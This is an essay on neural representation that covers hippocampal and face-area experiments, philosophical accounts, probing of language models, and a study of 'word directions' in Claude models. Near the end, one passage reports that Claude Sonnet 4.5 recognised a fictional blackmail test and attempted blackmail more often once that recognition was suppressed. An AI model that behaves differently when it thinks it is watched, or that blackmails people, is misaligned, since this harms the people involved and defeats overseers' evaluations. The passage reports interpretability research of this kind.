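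When the researchers made reward-zone cells fire outside the reward zone, the mice failed more trials by licking in the wrong place than when the researchers activated start-zone cells. Some mechanism that receives signals from the hippocampus must therefore respond differently to the two groups of cells, and the misplaced firing was an error that mattered to the mice. This is much better evidence of a consumer than a tuning curve is.

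It doesn't identify the consumer, though. *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior* examines one candidate pathway, from the hippocampus to the nucleus accumbens, a region that contributes to motivation. The paper notes that surprisingly little is known about which hippocampal outputs carry which kinds of information to guide behaviour.

The content is also uncertain, because Robinson and colleagues measured licking, not what the mice expected. The reward-zone cells might represent a place or the availability of a reward, or they might direct the mouse to lick. The mice ran past the reward zone more often when the researchers activated start-zone cells than when they activated reward-zone cells. We would expect this if the mice took themselves to be further back on the track. But mice normally run fast near the start, so the start-zone cells might instead direct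 them to keep running. Researchers could separate these possibilities by training the mice to do something other than lick in the reward zone. If the same cells still fired there, and activating them produced the new behaviour, this would count against a fixed instruction to lick.

The experiment also does not show that animals always need place cells to find their way. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals without a working hippocampus can still take new routes to a fixed goal. So taking a new route does not by itself show that an animal is using a map in its hippocampus.

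### Seeing a face with closed eyes

People can describe what stimulation does to them. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes a patient with electrodes at three sites in the fusiform face area, all of which responded selectively to faces. Researchers stimulated one site while he looked at his face in a mirror. Afterwards, he said one side of the face had changed, its features had turned into a cartoon, and one eye "became someone else's". He also reported seeing a face while his eyes were closed. Stimulating the other two sites, a centimetre away, did not distort anything.

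The reports he gave with his eyes closed are the most informative, because activity at this site had an effect that would have been appropriate if a face had been in view, and none was. So the processes behind his report must use activity from this part of the brain in some way. Baker and colleagues add that damage to the face area can impair face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. This is evidence that people need the area to recognize faces, in addition to the evidence that it can influence what they see.

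A recording would not have predicted the difference between the three sites, since all of them were selective for faces. The brain may still use the other two. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, notes that sensations are generally harder to produce by stimulating higher visual areas than by stimulating the primary visual cortex. Some patients report seeing faces or scenes, and others only spots of light or colour. The higher areas may normally use complex patterns of activity that a current from one electrode cannot easily produce.

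*Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes another patient, in whom stimulating parts of the brain's face network changed face-selective activity elsewhere, including in the opposite hemisphere. The vehicle of an illusory face may therefore be a pattern across the network rather than the activity at the electrode. Because the evidence is what a person says, we can't tell from it whether the face area's signals have any consumer simpler than the whole person.

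### Has anyone observed a map in the brain?

Facchin argues that nobody has observed a structural representation, such as an inner map, in neural activity. He is responding to philosophers who think these representations are literally parts of the mechanisms that explain cognition. If they are, he reasons, researchers should be able to observe and manipulate them like any other part.

Facchin adopts four conditions from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. The vehicle must share its target's structure, this similarity must guide the system's actions, the similarity must be able to guide them even when the target is not affecting the vehicle, and the system must be able to detect errors. Facchin takes the first condition to mean that each relevant part of the vehicle corresponds to exactly one part of the target, and that a single relation between parts of the vehicle matches a single relation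 between parts of the target.

A single neuron's response does not seem to meet this condition, because there is no obvious way to divide it into parts. No neuroscientist claims that the first impulse in a series represents the left end of a bar and the last impulse the right end.

The brain's maps of the body look more promising. In the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, neighbouring neurons tend to respond to neighbouring parts of the body. But if we could move the neurons around without altering their connections, the person's behaviour would presumably stay the same. Facchin also cites an experiment in which Hartmann and colleagues (2016) fitted rats with caps of infrared sensors and connected these to the body map. Some connections matched the map's layout and others did not. All the rats learned to tell the infrared lights apart, but they learned faster when the connections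 matched. Facchin concludes that the layout does not guide action, but he admits that the experiment also changed which sensors each neuron received signals from.

Place cells are a harder case for him, because changing which cells tend to activate which others would change what the brain does. He objects that place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so they do not correspond one-to-one with places.

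Facchin's last main candidate for a vehicle is the set of all the responses that a brain region can produce. Researchers often find that a region responds similarly to similar things, so the set mirrors the relations among those things. But a region can produce only one of these responses at a time, so the whole set never exists in the brain at once. Facchin therefore denies that it can be a vehicle.

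Facchin is convincing about the layout of the body map, but less so about place cells. On Shea's account, the same firing can have different contents when the brain is set up for different tasks. A cell that responds to a smell in one task could still stand for a single place while the rat is navigating. Facchin could reply that nobody has shown that the brain keeps these contents apart. Robinson and colleagues' experiment with mice does not show it either, because they changed which cells fired without changing the relations between them. A more direct test would be to alter the connections between place cells and see whether the animal's routes go wrong in the corresponding way.

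Even if Facchin is right, the brain might have representations of another kind. He thinks single neurons are more plausibly indicators, which signal that something is present without sharing its structure.

### The neuron as the only reader

Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, argues that we use "representation" for two things. What he calls a representation-as-origin is a pattern of firing across many cells, and a representation-as-input is the pattern of signals that arrives at a particular receiver. He thinks a perception must be of the second kind, because a pattern that nothing receives can't inform anything.

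Edwards concludes that every perception is an input to a single neuron, and that the brain contains very many copies of each perception, because only individual neurons take in many signals together and respond to the combination. If 73,456 of a million cells in the visual cortex are firing, perhaps only 6,228 of them send signals to any one cell in the temporal lobe, and a different selection goes to each cell in the frontal lobe. No part of the brain receives the whole pattern. He compares a perception shared among neurons to a group of people who each get one word of a newspaper and are supposed to understand the news together.

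Edwards knows that the neurons in his account sound like homunculi. He replies that if an inner receiver leads to a regress, so does a whole brain that receives signals from the senses, and that any solution for the brain may also work for one of its parts. But he then treats the match between a neuron's input and its meaning as a brute fact, although theories of content are supposed to explain that match.

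Edwards's comparison with the newspaper is also misleading, because a system can use a pattern that none of its parts receives as a whole. When the parts of a calculator each add one column of digits, none of them receives either number in full, but together they produce the correct sum. Edwards might answer that a calculator doesn't perceive anything, and perception is his main concern. However, his case is weak as an argument about which consumers can use a representation. Cao started from similar facts about how little each neuron receives and concluded instead that only the whole organism can be the consumer of rich content.

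### What researchers mean by "representation"

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed how researchers apply the word "representation". They sent 14,338 emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. They analyzed responses from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

Participants read about recordings of brain activity in people who were looking at pictures, for example of faces and houses. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would say that the activity represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, processed it or responded to it. Favela and Machery varied the description in three studies:

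- The activity came from a single neuron or from a whole brain area. This made very little difference to the answers.
- An area responded only to faces, or to houses as well. Psychologists were more willing to say that it represented faces if it responded only to them, but the effect for neuroscientists was not statistically significant.
- The description mentioned only a correlation, or also showed that the area was connected to a larger network for recognising faces. There was no evidence that this affected whether participants called the activity a representation.

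In a fourth study, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were generally unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house, though philosophers were somewhat less so.

A large majority in all three disciplines agreed that cognition involves representations. The scientists readily said that the activity in the examples responded to the stimulus, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented the stimulus, and most individual answers were also near the middle. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise and may not distinguish representations from natural signs. They suggest that scientists might reform it or give it up.

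The survey's examples described recordings and connections, but no experiments in which someone changed the activity and observed the effect. A neuroscientist who wants evidence of use before calling something a representation could reasonably have chosen the middle of the scale. In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) argues that its design is not suited to its conclusion, which he thinks depends on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts.

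The speakers in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, a discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025), also disagreed about neuroscientists' use of the word. The neuroscientist John Krakauer said his field uses it for information in neurons, which he thinks has nothing to do with the rich mental representations that people can lose through brain disease. Cao was happy for neuroscientists to keep using the word in their own way, provided they do not pretend to have explained mental representations. Machery suggested the imprecision might even be useful, and Favela compared "representation" to "gene", a loose term that may help different kinds of biologist talk to one another.

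In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond suggests why neuroscientists might not need a definition of representation. Someone who finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach might describe its voltages as 1s and 0s so that she can use logic to work out how its parts affect one another. Similarly, thinking of place cells as representing locations helps scientists model what causes what in the hippocampus. On this view, the experimenter does use representations, and this is not a flaw in her method. Whether the mouse also uses the cells to find its reward is a separate question.

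Some neuroscientists seem to have use in mind even when they report only correlations. In a small, informal poll at a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representations and at which level they published. Some people placed their thinking at a higher level than their publications, and nobody placed it lower.

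## Tests of use in artificial networks

Researchers can record and set every unit in an artificial neural network, so they can test directly whether a state that carries information also affects what the network does. But much of the research on what language models represent relies on a method that resembles decoding in neuroscience and has the same main weakness.

### What a probe shows

A probe is a model, usually a small one, trained to predict some property from a network's internal states. To test whether one layer of a language model encodes the number (singular or plural) of a sentence's subject, a researcher might record the layer's state for thousands of sentences, train a probe on some of these states with the correct labels, and test it on the rest.

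Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses probes to evaluate claims about what language models represent. If a probe succeeds on new sentences, the layer carries information about the property, and the probe's loss sets a minimum for how much. As Harding explains, a probe's expected loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains once we know the layer's state. It follows that

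I(property; state) ≥ H(property) − loss.

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the entropy H of the number label is 1 bit. A probe that always assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so the layer carries at least 0.85 bits of information about number. A probe that fails does not set an upper limit on this information, because a different probe might succeed.

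A successful probe shows that the state is a natural sign of the property. This may reveal very little about the network, since the sentence carries the same information. Even a layer with random connections will usually turn different sentences into different states, and a powerful enough probe can itself compute the subject's number from those states.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised control tasks in 2019 to detect when a probe has learned a task itself. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always have the label 7, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network was not trained to encode these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them itself. One probe might score 97% on parts of speech and 93% on arbitrary labels, while a simpler probe scores 95% and 70%. The simpler probe would be better evidence that the network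 encodes parts of speech, although its score on them is lower.

*Conditional probing* (2021) describes another control, which measures what a model's state adds to a baseline. A word alone is often enough to predict its part of speech, so a researcher can compare a probe that receives only the word with one that also receives the state. If the second probe does better, the state contains information that the word alone does not provide.

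### A unit that nothing reads

Controls like these make it more likely that a probe has found something in the network, but they don't show that the network uses it.

Suppose a network has two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Hidden unit 1 copies input 1, and hidden unit 2 copies input 2. The network's task is to report input 1, and its output is

output = (1 × unit 1) + (0 × unit 2).

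A probe that reads unit 2 recovers input 2 perfectly. But if we delete unit 2 by fixing it at 0, the output stays the same for all four input combinations. If we delete unit 1 instead, the output is always 0, which is wrong half the time. Training would not remove unit 2, because slightly changing its connection to input 2 would not change the loss. Unit 2 is a natural sign of input 2, but it doesn't represent anything within this network.

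Correlated inputs cause a further difficulty. If the two inputs agree on 90% of occasions, a probe that reads unit 1 can predict input 2 with 90% accuracy, and deleting unit 1 damages the output. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses information about input 2. To find the mistake, she has to look at the occasions when the inputs differ, because the output then always follows input 1. Showing that a network uses a state that carries information about something is therefore not enough to show that it uses that information.

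### Three criteria and their tests

Harding proposes information, use and possible misrepresentation as criteria for representation, and Geiger and colleagues use the same three. She takes them from existing theories, including Shea's, and treats them as components of a theory rather than a strict definition. Each criterion has its own kind of test, and only unit 1 passes all three.

| Criterion | Test | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
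|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe and compare it with controls | Carries input 1 | Carries input 2 |
| Use | Delete the information, or replace it with its value from another input | Output is wrong half the time | Output never changes |
| Possible misrepresentation | Give the state a wrong value and look for the matching wrong output | Output reports the wrong value | Output never changes |

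Testing for use is harder in a real model. We know every operation that the later layers perform, but not how they extract a property like grammatical number from thousands of values. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the ways later layers could extract it. An edit removes the information only if it makes every plausible successful probe less certain, and she suggests counting a probe as plausible only if it is linear and as small as possible. If the model does worse at its task after such an edit, that is evidence that it was using the information.

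The edit should also leave everything else in the state unchanged. Harding's example is a model that has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and correctly assigns a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". If it does this by representing the number of each noun, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the same state may also encode which noun is the subject. An edit that accidentally damaged this information could have the same effect, because the state would no longer encode whether the verb should agree with "man" or "children".

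Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, is an early test of this kind. They trained a linear classifier to find a property in a language model's states, removed the direction it used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could find the property. They then measured how much this changed the model's predictions of missing words, compared with removing random directions. A probe's accuracy in detecting a property was a poor predictor of how much removing that property changed the model's predictions.

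To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. If she is right, changing the model's internal state to encode a noun should make it accept the sentence. In a similar sentence that the model judges correctly, changing the state from noun to verb should make the model reject it. Such an experiment is more informative than deletion because the researcher predicts a particular mistake, not just worse performance.

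Not everyone accepts the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own, so a test for representations need not mention misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for its purposes because it already requires beliefs to be accurate, coherent, uniform and used. A natural sign cannot be wrong, so to know whether a state is more than a natural sign, we need some account of what its errors would be, even though these papers may have good reasons to leave the criterion out of a checklist.

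*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general. Her tests do depend on someone choosing a task and a measure of success. She designed them this way to avoid the dispute about whether a language model's states are about text or the world, so passing them does not show what a state's target is.

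### A board that a network never saw

The best-known example of a state that researchers could both read and edit comes from a network trained on the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it only to predict legal moves from written records of games, without giving it the rules or the state of the board. A move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, so which moves are legal depends on the colour of the disc on each square.

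Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's internal states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the example to show how probing can establish that a network carries information about something. Li and colleagues then changed the internal state so that the probe gave a different colour for one square, and let the network continue. Its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board, even for some boards that no legal game could produce.

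This meets all three criteria fairly well. The edited state misrepresented the actual game, and the network's mistakes were the ones we would expect if its predictions were based on the edited board. A general disruption would have made the predictions worse without making them fit another board.

Linear probes had done poorly at telling black discs from white ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that they did well if the labels were "mine" (the discs of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's). Whether a black disc is "mine" changes every turn, so a state that encodes "mine" in a single direction does not encode "black" in one. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher's categories differ from those the network encodes.

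### Readable but ineffective

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared what probes could read with what editing could change at different points in training. Xun used Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout their training, in six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun tested each size on four kinds of task at eight snapshots, from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

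The probes were measured by the probability that they would rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. They reached at least 0.99 at every model size from the first snapshot on. The models' own outputs took much longer to separate the cases. On the same measure, the largest model's outputs rose from 0.524 to 0.909 during training.

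Xun then added the probe's direction to the models' states to test whether this would push the output towards the correct answer, and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same size. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, the effect was within the range that random directions produced. In four others, all with snapshots from the first 2,000 steps, the edit pushed the output away from the correct answer. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

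According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal, but by this test most never became causal. The one positive result may be an accident, because about two of 48 comparisons would fall outside the range by chance if the scores were normally distributed. The test could also have missed a small effect in the two largest models, where the noise was greater than the largest effect in the study. However, stronger edits did not work better. A replication with two sizes of another model family found a weaker form of the same pattern.

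The early success of the probes is also hard to interpret. The tasks were simple, and the first snapshot came after 1,000 steps of training, so we don't know whether probes would have done just as well on an untrained network.

Since the models learned to give better answers, something inside them must have carried the relevant information to the output. The probe's direction may have been the wrong place to intervene, because later layers may get the answer from somewhere else. In the largest model, the states' typical size along the probe's direction grew 57-fold during training, yet pushing the states along it remained ineffective. So a direction can become more prominent without the rest of the network using it.

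### Probing for truth

Several research groups have looked for a direction that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this work rests on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single direction, so that every statement must count as one or the other. The second is that labels based on what people know are a good guide to what a model has learned. For example, a model may have no information about the city of Bissau, even though a researcher knows it is not in Congo. The third is that the signal is always at the last word or punctuation mark of a statement.

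They tested 16 models on three new sets of statements, about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each set contained true statements, false ones, and ones about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model should have evidence for or against the statements about invented things.

Their own method trains three probes to detect signals for "true", "false" and "neither". The probes use every part of a statement instead of only the end. A final step converts their scores into a set of possible answers that contains the correct label at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. A set that contains both "true" and "false" indicates uncertainty.

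Common probes failed to find a reliable direction for truth that generalized to other material, and in some settings they did worse than simply asking the model. The signals for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, and the models had a third kind of signal for statements that were neither. A probe with only two labels would have had to classify a statement about an invented city as "true" or "false", perhaps with high confidence.

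These results count against the idea that earlier probes had found something like a model's beliefs. The standard of uniformity says that a belief state should work in much the same way across different subjects. But even a better probe measures only covariation. The signal for "neither" might cause a model to answer "I don't know", or it might be a by-product of unfamiliar names that has no effect on the answer. Researchers would have to change the signal to find out.

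### When an intervention misleads

Interventions can also give the wrong answer, and the small network shows how. Suppose we change its output to

output = unit 1 + ReLU(unit 2 − 1).

Unit 2 can only be 0 or 1 on real inputs, so the second term is always 0 and the network behaves as before. But if a researcher sets unit 2 to 3, a value no input could produce, the output increases by 2, and she may conclude that the network uses this unit.

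The best control is to copy the new value from the network's own run on a different input. Geiger and colleagues point out that this method, called an interchange intervention, uses only values that actual inputs produce. In this network, copying can only set unit 2 to 0 or 1, and neither value has any effect.

Copying a unit's value from another run is not always enough, because values that each occur on real inputs may never occur together. Suppose units 2 and 3 both equal input 2, and the network adds ReLU(unit 2 − unit 3) to its output. The difference is always 0 on real inputs. If we run the network with input 2 at 0, but copy in unit 2's value from a run where input 2 was 1, the difference becomes 1 and the output changes through a route that the network never uses. We can detect this by copying both units together, which has no effect, or by blocking the route, which means holding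 the difference at 0 while the network runs normally. Blocking this route does not worsen performance, but blocking one that the network relies on should.

Deleting one part at a time can miss parts that a network uses if they have backups. Suppose units 1 and 4 both copy input 1, and the output is the larger of the two. Deleting either unit leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that the network uses neither. Deleting both makes the output wrong half the time, so the best control is to delete possible backups together.

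An experimenter who removes a property from one layer of a large model has to know where the backups are, because a later layer may work out the property again. She can check for this by training new probes on the later layers after the edit, or by holding the relevant values fixed in every later layer. A null result is still weaker evidence than a specific change in the output, because she may always have missed another copy.

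### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states by their effects instead of training a probe on labels. They studied Anthropic's Claude models and ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn uses this list and adds to it, and the final list determines which token the model is likely to produce next.

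Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in this list at one layer would affect the final list, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. For a state h at layer ℓ and position t, and a final state at the same or a later position t′, the estimate is the average

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over many positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying J by the weights that turn final states into words gives a direction for each word in the vocabulary. If a state is strong in the direction for "spider", it is of a kind that tends to make the model say "spider" now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out directions that are generally ready for use in speech, not ones that happen to lead to a word in one particular text.

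These directions should affect a model's output, because the method selects them for that effect. More surprisingly, they also affect intermediate steps that never appear in the output. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the "spider" direction is strong in its middle layers although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, these swaps produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

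Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly, to test whether exchanging the animals had worked only because the direction for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6". If so, both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth. But exchanging the animals took effect in earlier layers, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then computes how many legs it has.

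Another experiment compared the lens with a more ordinary probe. For each unspoken step, the researchers averaged the model's states over texts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the other steps. They then split the resulting direction into a part that a few of the lens's word directions could account for and a remainder. The first part made up only about 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping this part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%.

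Even the remainder seemed to work mainly by causing later layers to put the concept back into the word directions. Holding those directions at their original values throughout reduced the figure from 28% to 6%. Most of what an ordinary probe would pick up was therefore readable but had little effect of its own on these answers. This is some of the best evidence in a large model for the distinction between units 1 and 2.

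Whether a model uses a state can also depend on the task. For example, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked to name a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the word "Spanish" was about equally readable in all these tasks, so the researchers could not have used a probe to find out which tasks depended on it. This supports Harding's decision to define use relative to a task.

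The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its makers think it captures the model's underlying structure only partially. A failed test therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a representation. For example, swapping number words worked badly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in another way or uses directions other than the lens's for those words.

### Which part is the consumer?

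Harding divides a network at the layer being studied, calling everything before it the encoder and everything after it the decoder. The whole decoder is then the consumer, which is reasonable because it takes the layer's state as input and produces the output used to measure task performance.

A single later layer would be a more specific choice of consumer. It reads the state, but it produces another internal state, so its success depends on what the rest of the network does with it. Papineau's suggestion that each stage of processing in the brain is the consumer of the stage before faces the same difficulty. This is less serious in an artificial network, because training involves calculating how a change in each layer would affect the loss. Each layer's effect on the success of the whole network can therefore be measured, although the layer has no separate success of its own.

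An attention head, a component that moves information from one position in the text to another, often transmits a representation without being its consumer. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads that were best at passing on the word directions unchanged. In one experiment, they added a concept to the model's state while it was processing a question, then later had the model report what it had detected. Switching off these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. The heads were needed to deliver the concept, but some later process had to turn it into a report.

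The output is a product of the later layers, not a consumer of the hidden states. A person who reads it is a consumer of the words, and she can act successfully on a true answer without access to the states behind it. If developers use her reactions in further training, she may help shape those states and so help determine their function, but she still doesn't read them.

A person can become a consumer of hidden states by adding a reader, as in the login system that recognises people by their brain activity. The lens can also be such a reader. In a fictional scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. An auditor could use these words to find out that the model had recognised the test.

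In this case, the model also used the states that the auditor read. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. This intervention was needed to show that the model used the states, but not to show that the auditor could read them.

Many processes can also consume the same state. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a model's state for "France" with its state for "China" in texts about a country's capital, language and continent. The same edit led the model to give the capital, language and continent of China. This result addresses a difficulty for Shea's account, which is that different consumers might need the same state to correspond to different things. Here, several processes used the state to represent the same country.

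Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the edit produced the right answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when it was twice as strong. It worked best on questions about countries. Most failures came when the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens before the edit, so the lens may have missed the state that the model was using.

### A workspace and experience

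Gurnee and colleagues connect these findings with global workspace theory, which says that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Anthropic invited this and other outside assessments, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

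The word directions resemble a workspace in several ways. About 25 of them are active at a time, they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's states, and later layers amplify them much more strongly than random directions. With the most active ones removed, the model can still classify sentences and answer simple factual questions. But removing them nearly eliminates its ability to answer questions that require an unspoken step.

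The models also show something like the sudden commitment to one interpretation that the theory predicts. The researchers mixed the inputs for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the model's state changed smoothly with the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the layers, it switched sharply from one country to the other. A sharp switch alone is weak evidence of consciousness, since the switch behind a fuel gauge also changes state sharply. The models lack some features the theory attributes to brains, including clearly separate specialised processors and loops through which the workspace sends information back to them.

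These experiments all measure how the models use information. Philosophers use the term "access consciousness" for the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action, and they disagree about how it relates to subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that relationship. To conclude that the models have experiences, we would need the further premise that anything with this kind of organisation has them. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" cannot test that premise, because the predicted answer is the same whether or not the model experiences anything.

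The models' own descriptions of experience do not help much either. Removing the most active word directions made three Claude models use far less experiential language and sound more mechanical when describing their own stream of consciousness. The same thing happened when they described how a person feels on opening a letter from someone who has not written for years. The directions seem to help the models write about experience in general, including other people's.
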